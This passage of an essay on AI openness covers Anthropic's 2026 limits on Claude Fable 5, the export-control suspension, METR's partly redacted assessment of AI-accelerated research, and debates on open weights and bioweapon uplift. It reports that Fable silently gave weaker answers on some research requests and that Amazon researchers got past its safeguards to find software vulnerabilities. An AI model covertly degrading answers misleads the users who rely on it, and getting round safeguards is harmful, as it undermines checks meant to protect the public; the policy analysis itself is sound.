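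It is less clear what Cho's work at Genentech shows about openness. Drug companies patent their molecules and keep their data secret, so Genentech would not be expected to favor open publication. But Cho's group there used AI to design antibodies, and rules against AI that can design dangerous proteins or pathogens might have slowed that work. Genentech could therefore have had reasons both to keep its own results private and to oppose government limits on research. Cho worked there for almost all of his time at TMLR, which at least shows that he saw no difficulty in working for a company that keeps secrets while promoting open review elsewhere.

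Ortet gives him a new financial interest in models that other people give away and in keeping some of his own work private. None of this shows that money has shaped his opinions. He published his methods in Montreal before he had any of these jobs, and he helped pay for OpenReview while still at Genentech, with no obvious commercial return.

Cho has a long and consistent record of open publication, but most of that work was easy to share. A better translation system does little harm if misused, and the people who copy it mostly improve it. With a model that could guide a novice through making a virus, he would have to choose between sharing it and protecting the public, and he has not publicly faced that choice at the journal or the laboratory. He might face it at Ortet if its model of human biology becomes good enough to be dangerous. But patient privacy and the investor's financial interests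 would probably decide whether to release the model before its dangers were considered, and outsiders would learn little about what he thought of the risk.

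## The case for openness against the case for restriction

In June 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, restricted access to one of the world's most capable AI models, citing safety or security. Cho's statements don't mention either decision. Other people argued over them, and he is on record as sharing only a few of their points.

### Anthropic's limits on language-model research

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about dangerous subjects. When a classifier flagged a question about hacking or biology, the user saw a notice and got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

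Anthropic also restricted "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the largest language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips. In these cases, Fable gave weaker answers without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). But few people build language models, so a rule that affects this little traffic could still disrupt much of their work.

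Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but it wanted a barrier that would also stop people who ignore the terms. It added that the classifiers were narrowly targeted and should not affect most AI research.

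Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study models strong enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to write rules. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states and bring advanced AI before hardware is plentiful enough to make progress even more abrupt.

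Anthropic kept using the model for its own research, so the limits could slow its rivals without slowing Anthropic. The limits make sense as a safety measure only if Anthropic is more careful than the people it holds back. That may be true of some rivals, but the company described no exemption for developers with equally good safeguards.

The plan drew immediate criticism. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Lambert called it "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives two separate reasons for the anger: the secrecy and the decision to withhold the newest abilities from AI research at all.

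Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days and from then on sent flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while the company could release a hidden one quickly and aim it more narrowly. It called choosing the hidden one "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, according to Willison (2026), who welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

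This was an improvement for researchers. A graduate student who unknowingly gets bad advice from Fable may blame her idea for a failure that the tool caused. If she sees a notice, she can use another tool, though she still can't use the best model for that work.

Andrew Ng accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons but accused Anthropic of using safety as an argument to hinder potential competitors. He pointed out that the whole field, including Anthropic, had benefited from open research such as Google's paper on the transformer. Cho has also publicly supported open research, through the OpenReview appeal, but that appeal did not include accusations against any company.

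Anthropic had published its worry about speeding up others four months before the release, so it did not invent the worry to defend Fable. Its motive is still unclear, because the rule protects both the public and Anthropic's sales. A rule that exempted rivals who passed an outside safety inspection would have been much harder to explain as a commercial move.

### The export-control order

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it cut off access for everyone.

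Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The White House was reportedly worried that China could gain access, according to RANE (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, new releases from all the leading developers would essentially stop.

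Anthropic did not dispute the government's right to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village, a group of security researchers, likewise accepted that states may regulate AI companies but asked for a more transparent process. Much of this dispute was therefore about how governments should restrict models, and people who agreed about that could still disagree about openness.

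Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory known for open-weight models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

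Yann LeCun attacked the export ban at a trade fair in Paris, comparing it to a ban on the printing press, which had let everyone read the Bible and spread knowledge (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He also called it a fundamental flaw that American models are closed, and praised Chinese developers for publishing their models' weights.

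The comparison, which is LeCun's and not Cho's, works well for people who lost access to a teacher, a translator or a coding assistant. It is weaker for hacking, because a model can search for software flaws as well as describe them, which a book cannot do. LeCun also has an interest in the debate, since he founded AMI Labs, a company that favours open source.

### Does restriction concentrate power?

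Many defenders of openness argue that restriction is itself a danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in 2024 that the biggest danger of AI may be the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and that open models are an antidote. Their essay is Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* The argument has three steps:

1. Restriction leaves the strongest models with a few companies and governments.
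2. Outsiders cannot check what those holders claim about the models.
3. The holders gain money and political influence from their position.

The events of June only partly support the claim that restriction leaves few holders. Only trusted partners got Mythos 5, but Fable gave the public most of the same abilities. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the weaker model. Even when both models were unavailable, customers could use competing ones. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), by Nathan Lambert and the technology writer Kevin Xu, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly", but that leaves out Google.

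The evidence that outsiders cannot check the holders' claims is much stronger, and most of it comes from November. The evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the extra speed to AI.

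Readers could see this conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", the same reason it gave for limiting Fable. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

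Here a company withheld research findings about the process that Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. The redactions may have been justified, because a rival could learn from the evidence how to use AI to speed up its own research. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team might well have interpreted it differently, but no other team could examine it.

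In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it said it was plausible that the true figure was above two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR could check the company's claim and improve on it because it had access on Anthropic's terms, which a university group without that access could not have done.

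Whether the holders gain from restriction depends on who does the restricting. Anthropic stood to gain from the limits on language-model research if they slowed its competitors. It lost from the export controls, which took its best product off the market for almost three weeks. That a government can stop the company with one letter suggests that its power is limited. The government gained more, because Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic also began drafting an industry standard for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. They invited others to join, but large companies have an advantage when they write the first draft of a rule.

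Even if every step of the argument for openness is right, restriction may be justified when the danger it prevents is worse than the concentration it causes. Defenders of openness therefore need to show that the danger is small or that restriction won't reduce it. Their argument also applies less to a rule with published criteria and independent inspectors than to a private decision by one company.

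### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument against open weights is that their release is permanent. Yoshua Bengio made it in August 2024 while defending SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, he calls himself a lifelong supporter of open source but says it isn't good in all circumstances. His example is an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back.

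SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risks themselves, carry out basic safety tests and keep the ability to shut a model down quickly. Bengio stressed that the shutdown duty applied only while a model was under the developer's control, which was meant to let open-source developers comply. He expected testing to be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and thought that a democratic process rather than the most reckless company should decide how much risk to accept.

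Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, opposed the bill in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a word processor or a calculator, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that if the law made developers liable for general-purpose tools, only large companies with legal teams could afford to build them. He also warned that researchers would censor themselves, and that putting control in a few hands would create single points of failure. He wanted the law to regulate risky uses instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

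The events of June 2026 support both Bengio and Howard. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours and returned it with a new safeguard. If it had posted the weights on 9 June, neither the order of 12 June nor the new classifier could have reached the copies, which is Bengio's point. But because Anthropic could withdraw the model, one government letter was enough to cut off a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Someone with downloaded weights would have carried on working, so this is the kind of failure Howard feared.

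The argument from permanence depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond existing tools. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of a model adds a harm of h each month. If a closed developer stops the misuse after half a month, the total harm is 0.5h. If an open-weight model stays useful to criminals for 24 months, the total is 24h, or 48 times as much. But if a similar model is already freely available, h is close to zero, and so is the total harm in both cases.

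In July 2026 Ball, who had strongly criticized Anthropic's limits, remarked that open-weight models are effectively ungovernable. He was right that a developer has little control over what happens after release. Governments can still act against the people who misuse a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach for fake intimate images, by cracking down on the platforms that distribute them. This can work for images because the harm comes from their circulation. It would be a poor defence against an engineered virus, since the first successful misuse could kill a great many people before anyone could be prosecuted.

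Lambert and Xu reply that openness makes models safer, because more engineers can find and fix bad behaviour. This is persuasive for the software that runs a model but less so for the weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers like code, and a repaired version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded. They argue more persuasively that if the United States restricted open models, much of the world would adopt Chinese ones. American researchers would lose access to American open models, and anyone planning an attack could still download a foreign one.

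### How much danger do open weights add?

Narayanan and Kapoor helped organise a review of the evidence with Stanford researchers in 2023 and 2024. They found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. In a RAND exercise, for example, people with access to language models were no better at planning a biological attack than people with only the internet. Open image models were different, because people had already used them widely to make fake intimate pictures of real people.

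They also complained that speculative dangers such as human extinction distort the policy debate. Cho is on record as sharing this complaint, but not as sharing their conclusion that governments should leave open releases alone.

OpenAI ran a more demanding test in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained the model further to make it as capable as they could at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and other open-weight models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below the level of danger that OpenAI classes as high. It may have added to the biological abilities available from open models, but not substantially.

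This was the right comparison for a decision about release, because it accounted for what a determined person might do with the weights afterwards. The company that made it also wanted to release the model, so outsiders have a reason to repeat the test, and they can because the weights are public. But the result applies only to the models of mid-2025.

Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5 suggest that the danger has grown since then. In one trial, seven PhD chemists planned an attack with help from a version of the model without its usual safeguards, while three others had only the internet. The model helped significantly, but it could not remove some practical obstacles to the plans. With only three people in the comparison group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic also judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially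 improve their chances of success.

Anthropic never posted these weights, so the trials do not measure the marginal risk of any open release. But they do show that the reassuring results of 2024 no longer cover the strongest models. An open-weight model with the same abilities would give everyone the version without working safeguards. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 weakens the case for restriction on one narrow task, because withholding Fable could not hide vulnerabilities that other models could also find. Whether restriction makes sense therefore depends on the ability as well as the model. Lambert and Xu concede part of this, writing that open models that may reach the frontier are worth monitoring, but they don't say what should happen if monitoring reveals a problem.

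### Vetted access and delayed release

Vetted access is one option between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model from everyone outside the company. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to chosen partners who defend important software, and planned to let approved biologists use abilities it withheld from the public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI in the same month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

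Vetting addresses much of the worry about misuse but less of the worry about concentration of power, because the developer or the government still chooses who gets access. In describing its limits on language-model development, Anthropic mentions no route for approved researchers in that field, although they are the academics most directly affected. A university panel with published criteria and a right of appeal could choose the applicants instead, but the company could still withdraw the model, and then nobody could repeat the experiments.

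Access also depends on the government of the developer's country. Under the June order, a Korean student visiting Cho's laboratory in Brooklyn could not legally have used Fable, however carefully she had been vetted, while an American in the same laboratory could have.

The other compromise is delay, in which a developer keeps a model closed for, say, a year while defenders look for software flaws and outside testers study it, and then posts the weights. Academics would get a model they could examine and keep, though by then they might learn little from it about the newest models. A year would help against hacking, because companies can repair software in that time. It would not be enough for a biological danger that nobody could defend against, so release would have to depend on test results as well as the time elapsed. As with GPT-2, the delay also fails if someone else posts an equivalent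 model first.

Delayed release may work better for METR's redacted evidence than for model weights. Anthropic withheld the evidence because rivals could learn from it, but that reason weakens as rivals discover the same things themselves. Anthropic could commit in advance to publishing it after a fixed period unless an independent reviewer found a continuing danger. By then, competitors would gain little from it, and university researchers could check METR's conclusions.
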